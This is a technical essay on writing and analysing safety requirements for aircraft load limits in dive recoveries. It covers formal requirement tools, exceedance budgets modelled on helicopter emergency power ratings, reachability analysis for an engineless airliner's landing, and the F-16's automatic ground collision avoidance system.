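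Robustness becomes less reliable when a formula combines different units. Suppose the aircraft must always stay at or below 2.5 g and always stay above the ground. The 3 g pull exceeds the load limit by 0.5 g and clears the ground by 36 m. The 2.5 g pull just meets the load limit but would level out 49 m below the ground. Load in g can't be meaningfully compared with height in metres, so the designer has to divide each quantity by a reference amount. With references of 1 g and 100 m, the recovery scores −0.5 and the crash scores slightly better, at −0.49. With a reference height of 10 m, the crash scores −4.9, much worse than the recovery. When a controller is tuned to maximise robustness, the designer's choice of reference amounts therefore determines which failure counts as worse.

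### Three versions of the dive rule

The simplest version is the unconditional limit:

> The controller shall always satisfy load factor ≤ 2.5.

This gives the right answer at 3,000 m but causes a crash at 300 m.

Another version copies the law:

> The controller shall always satisfy: if there is no emergency, then load factor ≤ 2.5.

FRET has no word for "may", so a designer grants permission by narrowing the rule that forbids something. This version permits the 3 g pull whenever "emergency" is true, but it doesn't specify what makes it true. Before FRET can analyse requirements, the engineer must declare each variable as an input, which the surroundings set, or an output, which the system controls. If "emergency" is an output, the controller can satisfy the requirement by switching it on at takeoff and leaving it on, so that the limit never applies.

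If "emergency" is an input, its source determines when the limit is lifted. A signal that detects dives steeper than 20 degrees would lift the limit at 3,000 m as well as at 300 m. A ground warning would also lift it during false alarms, which pilots have reported from holding patterns. Whatever the source, the exception has no upper bound, so even a 4 g pull would comply with the rule, although it exceeds ultimate load.

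A better guard compares the height the aircraft needs with the height it has. By the pull-up formula, recovering at 2.5 g from a dive at angle θ takes

height needed = (V²/g) ln[(2.5 − cos θ)/1.5].

The rule then has two parts, one for the guard and one for an absolute cap. The cap is the ultimate load factor of 3.75 g less a margin, here 0.25 g:

The controller shall keep the load factor at or below 2.5 whenever the height needed is no greater than the height available. It shall keep the load factor at or below 3.5 at all times.

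The table below applies the rule to an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s. The load factor needed is the lowest constant load factor that avoids the ground, and the last column assumes the hardest pull the rule permits.

| Height available | Load factor needed | Guard | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 1.12 g | false | 2.5 g | clears easily |
| 400 m | 2.30 g | false | 2.5 g | clears by 51 m |
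| 300 m | 2.76 g | true | 3.5 g | clears by 87 m |
| 250 m | 3.12 g | true | 3.5 g | clears by 37 m |
| 200 m | 3.67 g | true | 3.5 g | hits the ground |

In theory, a pull at the full ultimate load from 200 m would clear the ground by 6 m. The margin rules out this pull, despite its slim chance of success, to allow for overshoot and for errors in measuring the load. A margin of 0.5 g would raise the lowest recoverable height from 213 m to 236 m.

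The robustness of the guard shows how much sensor error the rule can tolerate. At 300 m the guard is true by 49 m, so an altimeter that reads 50 m too high would remove the exception when the aircraft needs it. At 3,000 m the guard is false by about 2,650 m, so only an error that large would lift the limit by mistake.

The rule still leaves too little margin. At 185 m/s, the aircraft needs just under 299 m of the 300 m available, so the guard stays false and the aircraft clears the ground by less than 2 m. The designer should add a buffer to the height needed, large enough to cover the roughly 35 m that the aircraft loses while the load builds.

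The cap also allows 3.5 g where 2.76 g would do. The law's phrase "to the extent required" has an exact counterpart here, which comes from solving the pull-up formula for load factor:

load factor needed = (E − cos θ)/(E − 1), where E = exp(gh/V²) and h is the height available.

A designer could permit this value plus, say, 0.25 g, up to the cap. From 300 m that would allow 3 g.

The most serious omission is that neither part of the rule makes the aircraft pull up. A controller that flew straight into the ground at about 0.9 g would comply with both. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports a similar gap. Modelling the software's requirements in the language Alloy revealed a case in which the system identified a threat but performed no avoidance manoeuvre. The dive rule needs a companion requirement that the aircraft always stay above the ground.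 The requirement to recover should also take effect before the guard becomes true. Otherwise a controller could delay recovery until the higher limit applied, and one trained by trial and error might learn to do so.

### Conflicts, dead guards and gaps

Adding the requirement to stay above the ground brings back the original conflict, and a simple search for contradictions would miss it. "Always stay at or below 2.5 g" and "always stay above the ground" are consistent, because an aircraft in level flight satisfies both. The two requirements conflict when something such as wake turbulence puts the aircraft into the dive.

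Engineers therefore check whether requirements are realisable. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) calls requirements realisable if some implementation could always meet them, whatever the environment does. If they are not, FRET can identify the smallest sets of conflicting requirements and show a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

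The computed guard makes more dives survivable, but the full set of requirements is still unrealisable. In the 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, no pull within the 3.5 g cap can save an aircraft that starts below 213 m. The designers can relax one requirement, or state an assumption that the aircraft never gets into that position and find a way to enforce it. Hobbs and colleagues had the same problem with the airspace boundary. Based on their analysis, they required a check, before the network took control, that the aircraft was far enough from the boundary for the software to keep it inside.

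Some rules pass the realisability check because they are too loose. The vague version of the dive rule passes because a controller that can set "emergency" itself can always comply. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation*, from a European research project, lists two further checks that help. One looks for unconstrained outputs, and would flag "emergency" because no requirement determines its value. The other looks for vacuity, where a requirement holds only because its condition never comes true. This would happen if the guard also required the aircraft to be already pulling more than 2.5 g, because the limit prevents that until the guard is true.

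Separate rules leave a gap when their conditions don't cover every case. A designer might apply the 2.5 g limit when the aircraft has at least 50 m more height than it needs, and the 3.5 g limit when it has less than it needs. In the dive, that leaves no limit between 349 m and 399 m.

Pressburger and colleagues found a gap like this in a NASA design for an electric aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. The aircraft was supposed to pass through two intermediate modes as it slowed to land. The team wrote requirements for each change of mode, such as leaving wing-borne flight when the airspeed fell to 90 knots. FRET's analysis then produced a sequence in which the aircraft went straight from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight at about 120 knots. This broke no requirement, because the team had specified when the aircraft should change mode but not that it should otherwise stay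 in the same one. The team then added a "stay" requirement for each mode.

The team then asked whether the aircraft could complete the change within ten time steps, starting at 120 knots and slowing by at most 10 knots per step. The analysis showed that it needed eleven steps, ten to slow to 20 knots and one more for the mode to change. A person could work this out by hand, but could easily set too short a deadline without doing the sum. FRET also helped the team generate monitors, small programs that detect when the aircraft breaks a requirement in flight. A monitor for the dive rule could record the height, speed and load whenever the limit rose, much as a pilot reports a deviation.

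Kerianne Hobbs, who led the VISTA analysis, had earlier studied the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system to find requirements that any last-moment collision avoidance system would share (*Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs*, Georgia Tech, 2020). She turned them into formal templates that also covered human interaction, faults and interlocks, applied the templates to a spacecraft manoeuvring close to another object, and checked the results with a model checker. Slides on a similar tool, SpeAR, report that its sentence patterns could express 90% of the ground collision system's requirements (*Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems*). Structured language can evidently express most of what such a system has to do.

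The mathematics is a bigger obstacle. In their study of the Lockheed Martin problems, Mavridou and colleagues note that the solvers behind these checks typically cannot handle logarithms or trigonometric functions, and the dive guard contains both. In one of the problems, a monitor that warns when an aircraft nears a speed at which it could no longer fly up to avoid danger, even square roots made the analysis difficult. For the dive rule, a designer could treat "height needed" as a number supplied from outside, but then the check would not capture how that height falls as the aircraft levels out. Replacing the formula with straight-line segments that never underestimate the height would keep that connection, but it would lift the limit slightly too early in some dives.

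### Switching at the boundary

Because the "height needed" changes during the recovery, the guard can turn false before the recovery is complete. Suppose the aircraft pulls 3 g from 300 m. After about 1.9 seconds it is 144 m up, its dive has flattened to 19 degrees, and it has just enough height to level out at 2.5 g. The guard turns false and the limit drops back to 2.5 g. The aircraft then skims the ground instead of clearing it by 36 m, as it would have at 3 g. If it sinks slightly more than the formula predicts, the guard turns true again, and the limit can switch back and forth for the rest of the recovery.

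Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for switching on and off. The NASA aircraft leaves wing-borne flight at 90 knots but does not return to it until it exceeds 100, so a small change in speed cannot make it alternate between modes. In the dive, the higher limit could begin when the aircraft would hit the ground with a 2.5 g pull, and end when it would clear the ground by 20 m with the same pull. In a 3 g pull from 300 m, the aircraft meets the condition for ending the higher limit at a dive angle of about 12 degrees.

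A latch holds the exception open until the aircraft meets a separate condition for ending it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched run-time assurance from designs that can hand control back and forth frequently. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches* (2021) uses latching for a fallback that must act at once to prevent a complete loss. For the dive, the natural condition is that the aircraft has stopped descending. The rule then becomes a pair of modes:

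> Upon normal mode and height needed > height available, the controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy recovery mode.
>
> Upon recovery mode and flight path level or climbing, the controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy normal mode.
>
> In normal mode, the controller shall always satisfy load factor ≤ 2.5.
>
> In recovery mode, the controller shall always satisfy load factor ≤ 3.5.

Each mode also needs a stay requirement, for the reason Pressburger and colleagues discovered. With the latch in place, the aircraft can hold 3 g until it levels out and keep its 36 m of clearance.

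Latching makes a false alarm more harmful, because a single bad height reading in a descent can now raise the limit for several seconds. FRET lets designers require a condition to persist before it takes effect. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a robot that has to respond only after its power consumption and the wind speed have both stayed high for a set time. In the dive, though, the software has little time to confirm the guard, because after about 0.9 seconds the aircraft can no longer recover within the 3.5 g cap.

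## Limiting how far and how long an aircraft may exceed its normal range

In recovery mode, the dive rule allows up to 3.5 g until the aircraft levels out, however long that takes. The harm from an overload can depend on its duration as well as its size, so a designer may want to limit both. One way to do this is to divide the load factor into three regions. Up to 2.5 g is the nominal region, where the aircraft can stay indefinitely. Between 2.5 g and 3.5 g is the degraded region, where every moment adds to a penalty. Anything above 3.5 g is forbidden. An exceedance budget then caps the total penalty. This approach is called graded safety because it treats some states as undesirable but still acceptable. When requirements conflict and a ranking determines which one gives way, a budget limits how far it does so.

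### Emergency power for helicopters

Some helicopter engines already have limits of this kind. If one engine of a twin-engine helicopter fails during takeoff or landing, the other has to supply enough power to climb away or land. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (1996) introduced two emergency ratings for this. The remaining engine may run at its 30-second power for up to 30 seconds at a time, and at a lower 2-minute power for up to two minutes at a time. The pilot can use each rating up to three times in a flight, and unused seconds do not carry over. The FAA added the limit of three uses after a commenter noted that people at a public meeting disagreed about how many a flight should allow.

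Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a pilot can use 30-second power only after an engine has failed or been shut down as a precaution. The helicopter must warn the pilot when the period begins and ends, and it must record each use. Mechanics must then inspect the engine.

According to the FAA's *Guidance for 30-Second and 2-Minute One-Engine-Inoperative (OEI) Ratings* (2009), automatic controls should keep the engine's speed, temperature and torque within the limits for 30-second power, but should not cut the power after 30 seconds. Exceeding those limits is dangerous because the engine may already have used most or all of its design margin, and the helicopter has no other engine to fall back on. A pilot who needs 35 seconds of this power to land safely can use it for that long under section 91.3(b), the emergency exception for pilots.

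The dive calls for a similar arrangement. If the altimeter read slightly too high, the aircraft could use up its budget before it was safe. If the software then restored the 2.5 g limit to prevent wear, it would cause a crash. A cut-off makes sense only after more time than any real recovery would take. In this dive, even a 2.5 g pull levels the aircraft in 6.9 seconds, so a load still above 2.5 g after 10 seconds points to a fault.

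Engine makers must also test what the extra power does to the engine. After the usual 150-hour endurance test, the engine goes through a two-hour sequence with eight 30-second bursts at the highest rating. Some parts may be unfit for further use afterwards, but the mounts, cases, bearing supports, shafts and rotors must keep their structural integrity. Engineers then take the engine apart to look for damage such as creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. The FAA also describes a test that increases the fuel flow until the engine fails or starts to lose power, which shows how much margin the rating leaves. The manufacturer uses these results to decide what mechanics should check after each use of the extra power, and how much service life to deduct from parts that wear out through repeated loading.

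### Which emergencies a budget can cover

A budget for exceeding an aircraft's normal range is useful only if the designer knows which emergencies it is large enough for. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) show how to calculate this in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a goal, such as a safe touchdown, to find every state from which a controller can reach it without breaking a constraint. It treats the flight as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst possible wind within set bounds, so a state is included only if the controller can succeed in every wind within those bounds.

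The standard version of the method treats every constraint as hard. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin added a soft constraint and a budget, Q, for how many seconds the aircraft may violate it. In a simple example, a vehicle that moves only up and down has one second to land from a height of up to 18 m. It must never exceed 15 m/s and should stay below 10 m/s. The set of starting states from which the vehicle could land safely grew with each increase in the budget, from zero to 0.06, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. With a budget of zero, the set is the same as in the standard version.

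Counting seconds treats a slight exceedance and a severe one alike. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, replaced the count with a cost that can depend on how far the aircraft is outside its normal range. Their method has five ingredients:

- The hard set, C₁, contains every state the aircraft may enter. Everything outside it is forbidden.
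- The nominal set, C₂, lies inside C₁. The states in C₁ but not in C₂ form the degraded region.
- The target set, T, contains the states that count as a safe touchdown.
- The violation cost, ℓ(x), is the cost per second of being in state x. It is zero in C₂ and positive outside it.
- The budget, Q, is the greatest total cost allowed before landing.

If the aircraft lands at time τ, its total cost is

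J = ∫₀^τ ℓ(x(s)) ds.

A starting state belongs to the safe-landing set, R(Q, ℓ), if the controller can bring the aircraft to T while keeping it within C₁ and J no greater than Q, whatever the wind does. The aircraft must also be back in C₂ when it touches down.

To calculate this set, the computer adds the remaining budget, z, to the quantities that describe the aircraft's state. The budget starts at Q and falls at the rate ℓ(x). The computer scores each flight by its largest violation: how far the aircraft strays outside C₁, how much it exceeds the budget, or how far it is from T or C₂ at touchdown. For each state, it finds the best score the controller can guarantee in the worst wind. If that score is zero or less, the state belongs to the safe-landing set.

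Mballo and colleagues prove that raising the cost of exceedance can never enlarge this set. In symbols, if ℓ₁(x) ≤ ℓ₂(x) for every state x, then

R(Q, ℓ₂) ⊆ R(Q, ℓ₁).

This is because a flight that stays within the budget at the higher cost must also do so at the lower one. Likewise, a larger budget can never shrink the set, so if Q₁ < Q₂, then R(Q₁, ℓ) ⊆ R(Q₂, ℓ). They also prove that the edge of the set moves gradually when the designer adjusts the cost gradually, so a small adjustment won't suddenly make a large group of emergencies unrecoverable.

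This budget applies to each flight, unlike the limits on average cost that are common in machine learning. The guarantee depends on how accurate the aircraft model and the assumed wind bounds are.

### An airliner without engines

Both papers apply the method to a 60-tonne airliner, based on the DC-9-30, that has lost all its thrust near the ground. In the 2026 version, the aircraft's nominal speed range is 66 to 79 m/s, but it may fly at 61 to 84 m/s. It starts at a height of up to 36 m, descends at no more than 3 degrees, and must touch down at a vertical speed of at most 0.91 m/s. The only control is the angle of attack.

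The cost per second in the degraded region is

ℓ = 1 − exp(−K d/α),

where d is the distance outside the nominal set and α is the greatest such distance within the hard set. K grows with a parameter λ, which the designer can adjust. The cost starts at zero on the edge of the nominal set and approaches 1 per second further out. With the budget set to Q = 5, the aircraft can therefore spend at least five seconds in the degraded region.

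Mballo and colleagues then required that the safe-landing set include at most 35% of the degraded region, and looked for the λ that allowed safe landings from the greatest height. Raising λ shrinks the safe-landing set, so the set includes less of the degraded region, but the greatest safe height also falls. The best choice is therefore the lowest λ that meets the 35% limit, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This gave λ = 3.66 and a greatest safe height of 33.46 m.

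The results at 30 m are the most useful for the argument about fixed limits. For all three values of λ compared at that height (0, 3.66 and 25), every state from which the aircraft could land safely was in the degraded region. A hard limit at the nominal speed range would therefore have ruled out every safe landing from 30 m. The 2025 paper found the same effect above roughly 22 m, with slightly different speed limits. The likely cause is that an airliner without thrust loses speed on such a shallow path, so a longer descent has to begin faster than the nominal range allows.

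The 35% figure is a share of the degraded region's volume, measured across speed, path angle and height, not a share of the flight. Q, not this figure, limits how long the aircraft spends outside its nominal range. The figure also gives equal weight to a state just outside the nominal range and one on the edge of a stall. Mballo and colleagues suggest measures based on the worst flight path as future work, and these would probably mean more to a regulator. The value 3.66 cannot be interpreted by itself, since its effect depends on how K grows with λ.

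The aircraft model is also very simple. It treats the airliner as a point with a speed, path angle and height, and lets the controller change the angle of attack instantly. A real aircraft takes time to rotate, which matters when it is 30 m above the ground. Adding detail requires much more computation because the computer divides every quantity into a grid. With 100 values for each, the three quantities and the budget make 100 million combinations. The dive example would also need load factor as a fifth quantity, to represent the time a pull takes to build, which would make 10 billion.

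### Two ways to survive the dive

The simple pull-up formula shows how a budget would work in the dive. Suppose the budget limits the load factor in excess of 2.5 g multiplied by time, so that one second at 3.5 g uses 1 g-second. The aircraft makes best use of its budget by pulling 3.5 g at the start and dropping to 2.5 g when the budget runs out, because flattening the path early slows the rest of the descent.

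| Budget | Lowest height from which the aircraft can recover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 349 m |
| 0.5 g-seconds | 320 m |
| 1 g-second | 294 m |
| 2 g-seconds | 252 m |
| 4.2 g-seconds or more | 213 m |

Increasing the budget makes more dives survivable, as the monotonicity result implies, until the aircraft is pulling 3.5 g, the hard limit, all the way to level flight. Any further increase has no effect. The first g-second lowers the recoverable height by 55 m and the second by 42 m, so a small budget provides much of the benefit of a large one.

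To recover from 300 m, the aircraft needs a budget of about 0.87 g-seconds. A gentler pull of just over 2.75 g, held until the aircraft is level, would also work but would use more g-seconds. If the designer squares the excess load before multiplying by time, so that large overloads count for more, the gentler pull uses less of the budget than the harder one.

| Plan | Time above 2.5 g | Excess × time | Squared excess × time |
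|---|---|---|---|
| 2.755 g until level | 5.9 s | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 3.5 g for 0.87 s, then 2.5 g | 0.87 s | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Both plans barely clear the ground, so the designer's choice of cost formula also determines how the aircraft will fly. A budget that counts only seconds, as in the 2025 paper, favours the harder pull by nearly seven to one, and the exponential cost in the 2026 paper would favour it too. The exponential curve is steepest at the edge of the nominal range and flattens further out, so each additional g adds less cost than the one before. This conflicts with Mballo and colleagues' reason for choosing the formula, which was that small excursions outside the nominal range matter little and large ones matter a great deal. Their proofs also cover costs that grow faster with distance, and squared excess would qualify if the designer capped it outside the hard set.

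The right formula depends on how the structure fails. Creep in a hot turbine blade builds up over time, so time limits are reasonable for engines. Whether a wing at ordinary temperatures bends permanently depends mainly on the highest load it carries, and holding that load for a few more seconds makes little difference. Each recovery also adds one large load cycle to the wing's fatigue, and a cycle that peaks at 3.5 g does more damage than one that peaks at 2.75 g. Both considerations favour the gentler pull, and therefore a cost that rises steeply with load. Tests on the actual airframe, including older ones, should determine how steeply it rises. Mballo and colleagues suggest a stricter cost for an aircraft whose parts are close to the end of their fatigue life, and they say that finding a systematic way to design the cost is an important next step.

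Pulling harder from the start causes more wear, but it leaves more room for error if the height reading is wrong. After 0.87 seconds, the aircraft that began at 3.5 g could still gain 87 m of clearance by continuing to pull that hard, while the aircraft on the gentler plan could gain only 64 m by switching to 3.5 g at that moment. A designer who is unsure of the altimeter might accept some extra damage for the additional 23 m.

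### Budgets compared with penalties

Soft constraints are already common in model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans the next few seconds, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. If the constraints conflict, as they do in the dive, no plan satisfies them all and the calculation fails. The usual remedy is a slack variable. Instead of requiring n ≤ 2.5, the designer requires

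n ≤ 2.5 + s, with s ≥ 0,

and adds a penalty for s to whatever else the controller is trying to minimise, such as fuel use or deviation from the planned route. The controller can now always find a plan that meets the load constraint, at a price.

As with the violation penalty, the penalty on s can be proportional or squared. A proportional penalty favours a short, hard pull, while a squared penalty spreads the excess over a longer time. The squared penalty has a further drawback in normal flight. It is almost zero for the first hundredth of a g above the limit, so the controller may exceed the limit slightly just to follow its route more closely. A proportional penalty avoids this if it is high enough to outweigh any such benefit.

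Mballo and colleagues argue that slack variables relax hard constraints to keep the calculation solvable, whereas their budget applies to constraints that are soft by nature. In practice, a penalty discourages exceedance but does not cap its total. A controller that replans every tenth of a second could allow a small exceedance each time and accumulate a large one. A penalty also does not identify the dives from which the aircraft can recover. However, the budget method needs a long calculation beforehand and becomes impractical for detailed models, while suitably simple predictive controllers can run in flight. A designer could combine the two by having the controller keep a running total of the exceedance and treat the remaining budget as another constraint.

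### Does a budget invite routine use?

One objection is that people and controllers tend to use whatever they are allowed. If an aircraft may accumulate 2 g-seconds above its limit on every flight, the budget alone doesn't stop it from using them at 3,000 m to make a turn slightly tighter.

Under the helicopter rules, pilots can use the emergency ratings only after losing an engine. The FAA intends them for one use per flight, even though manufacturers must show that the engine can survive three. Mechanics must carry out the prescribed inspection and maintenance before the next flight, even if the pilot used the power by accident or in an emergency that did not need it. Every use therefore takes the operator time and money. The guidance recommends that only maintenance staff be able to reset the recorder. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2008) later revised the ratings to reflect how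 crews had used them and what manufacturers had learned from certifying them.

The cost of an inspection will not affect a controller's choices unless its designers build that cost in. A better safeguard is to make the allowance depend on need. Mballo and colleagues define Qmin as the smallest budget that still allows a safe outcome from a given state. For the dive at 300 m, Qmin is 0.87 g-seconds. At 3,000 m it is zero, because the aircraft can recover within 2.5 g. A rule that allows Qmin plus a small margin for error, and nothing when Qmin is zero, would forbid the tighter turn. This rule refines the guard that compares the height needed with the height available by also determining how much exceedance the situation justifies.

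Operators can also come to rely routinely on an exceedance without using it, which is harder to prevent. The FAA expected helicopters with the new ratings to carry heavier loads, or to take off from smaller fields, without becoming less safe. A helicopter can carry only as much as one engine could handle if the other failed, so a stronger emergency rating permits a heavier takeoff. The crew may never use the emergency power, but they rely on it every time they take off at the higher weight. An operator could do the same with the dive rule by letting aircraft fly lower or descend more steeply because they can now pull 3.5 g. The exceedance would then be part of the normal plan rather than a last resort. The designer can prevent this by requiring all planned flying to leave enough height for a recovery at 2.5 g, and keeping the extra load for unplanned situations.

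The budget also needs to cover more than one flight. If it resets after every landing, an aircraft could exceed 2.5 g every day without breaking the rule, while the damage adds up. Deducting each exceedance from the life of the wing, as manufacturers do for engine parts, would reveal frequent exceedances in the maintenance records long before the wing wore out.

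## Automatic ground collision avoidance: intervening only when recovery is about to become impossible

The guard in the dive rule compares the height an aircraft needs to recover with the height it has. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16s have carried since 2014, makes much the same comparison. When a crash is imminent, it takes over from the pilot, flies the aircraft away from the ground and hands back control.

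Automatic ground collision avoidance is meant for pilots who cannot respond to a warning. A fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn is incapacitated for about 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025). Other pilots lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground.

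### A prediction instead of a minimum altitude

The simplest automatic protection would pull the aircraft up whenever it sinks below a set altitude. The F-22 has roughly this kind of system, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as a "line in the sky".

A good floor is hard to set because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. By the pull-up formula, an aircraft at 200 m/s with a 2.5 g limit needs about 1,170 m to recover from a 60-degree dive, 349 m from a 30-degree dive and only 10 m from a 5-degree descent. A floor at 1,200 m would leave enough height for all three recoveries, but the aircraft could never land or practise low flying. Lowering the floor to 100 m would allow low flying but leave too little height to recover from either of the steeper dives.

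Auto GCAS replaces the minimum-altitude floor with a prediction of whether the aircraft would still clear the terrain if recovery started now. As long as it would, the pilot can fly as low as the mission requires.

### From sensing to hand-back

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by developers of an open-source version, divides the system into a monitor, which detects an imminent collision, and a controller, which flies the recovery. The monitor needs the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and a map of the ground. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it.

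The monitor uses these to predict the path the aircraft would take if it began the recovery at once. It looks up the height of the ground along that path and adds a margin, the terrain clearance buffer. If the predicted path touches the buffer, the controller takes over. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the takeover approaches.

The F-16 then rolls its wings level before pulling 5 g, because rolling under a heavy load would strain the structure. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about recoveries in small aircraft in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. Once the danger has passed, the pilot gets control back.

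Pilots insisted on being able to override the system, and an early test team let them do so at any time. According to the engineer Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, even a slight push on the controls in the wrong direction during tests over terrain could take the aircraft below its minimum height. A recovery that starts at the last moment leaves no margin for error if a disoriented pilot intervenes. The version in service still has an override, unlike Airbus's load limit.

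### Why avoiding the collision comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the flight more dangerous than it would be without it.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's purpose ranks last among its priorities because an F-16 spends almost all its time in no danger of hitting the ground, under the control of a competent pilot. Over thousands of hours, even a small rate of mistaken takeovers would produce far more mistakes than rescues, and any of those mistakes could cause an accident. For example, the system switches itself off if the sensors cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up in an inverted aircraft would send it into the ground.

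Avoiding interference with the pilot takes priority over rescue because pilots can turn the system off. Earlier equipment only gave warnings, and gave too many. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) called this the main weakness of the technology at the time and noted that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), the developers' own account, also ranks preventing nuisance above recovery.

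### Asking pilots when they would pull up

To keep the system from interfering, its designers had to find out what pilots regard as interference. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain in a range of conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

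An automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts after the point at which the pilot would already have acted. The aircraft is lost if the recovery starts after the last moment at which the aircraft could clear the ground with its hardest pull. Engineers call the time between these two points the nuisance budget, which is unrelated to an exceedance budget. Aviation Today (2018) puts the nuisance budget at 1.5 seconds, citing a member of the programme.

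Earlier work had defined nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because an aircraft that is descending faster will reach the ground sooner from the same height. In 1.5 seconds, the aircraft in the dive example falls 150 m, while an aircraft descending at 5 degrees and the same speed falls 26 m.

The pilots also objected to recoveries that were too gentle. They wanted recoveries to be "aggressive and timely", using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and starting neither early nor too late. A slow, early pull-up feels like interference even when the danger is real, because the pilot could have waited and then pulled harder.

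Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who named the lack of false alarms as the main reason they trusted the system. These pilots knew the system unusually well, so the finding may not hold for every squadron.

### What a higher load limit does to the trigger

In the dive example, a system that is allowed to pull harder can wait longer before it intervenes. It has to start its recovery at the height needed for the pull plus a buffer. Part of that buffer covers the height lost while the load builds, at 3 g per second in this example.

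| Load permitted | Height for the pull | Lost while the load builds | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 349 m | 27 m | 376 m |
| 3.0 g | 264 m | 35 m | 299 m |
| 3.5 g | 213 m | 43 m | 256 m |

A real system would add more margin for errors in the terrain map and the altimeter. With the aircraft falling at 100 m/s, allowing a 3.5 g pull-up instead of 2.5 g delays the trigger by 1.2 seconds. Some pilots will pull up by themselves during that time, so the system will intervene less often.

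A tight load limit makes an automatic recovery system more annoying to pilots as well as less capable, because the system has to intervene earlier. Pilots would tolerate a recovery that begins within 1.5 seconds of the last chance, which means below about 406 m if 3.5 g is the hardest pull available. A system limited to 2.5 g would trigger at 376 m, leaving only 30 m for all other errors. In a 60-degree dive it would exceed the 1.5-second nuisance budget, since it would have to act about 2.5 seconds before a 3.5 g recovery became necessary.

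However, waiting until the last moment subjects the aircraft to the hardest permitted pull every time. An aircraft that enters the dive at 300 m needs about 3 g if it reacts at once, allowing for the time the load takes to build, and 3.5 g if it waits for the 3.5 g trigger. This hardly matters in an F-16, whose pilots exceed 5 g in ordinary training, but an airliner would exceed its limit load in every intervention.

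An aircraft with nobody aboard has no pilot who would be annoyed by early recoveries. Its designers can therefore start the recovery whenever the aircraft descends through the 2.5 g trigger height, and reserve loads above 2.5 g for dives that begin below that height, after an upset near the ground.

### The record in service

Before the system entered service, the Air Force tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups. Air Combat Command reports that none failed. If those pull-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate would very likely be below 0.2%, but engineers planned the tests, and real emergencies are less predictable.

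AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, and one later rescue would explain the difference. Asia Times reported no saves for the newer F-35A by late July 2020, when 92% of the Air Force's and Air National Guard's F-35As had software that could run the system.

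Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, as in two incidents over Nevada in January and July 2020, described in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

In the best-known case, from 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of just over 8 g. According to AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the F-16 dived for about twenty seconds in full afterburner before the system acted, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the nose almost 55 degrees down. A 5 g recovery would need about 3,800 feet by the pull-up formula, assuming constant speed. If the altitude is measured from sea level, the remaining 5,000 feet or so had to cover the height of the terrain, the roll to wings level, the build-up of load and the buffer.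 The aircraft was losing about 900 feet every second, so a delay of a few seconds would have used up most of those 5,000 feet. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, so the recovery was not entirely automatic.

The crashes a system fails to prevent matter as much as its saves. FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s have had no ground collisions in the more than eight years since they received the system. It cites no accident reports, and the project's members are building a similar system, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

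Taiwan lost an F-16V without Auto GCAS at sea on 6 January 2026. Its pilot had reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, argues that Auto GCAS would not have helped, because it takes its data from that computer. If he is right, the design is limited because the same fault can deprive the pilot of flight data and disable the protection.

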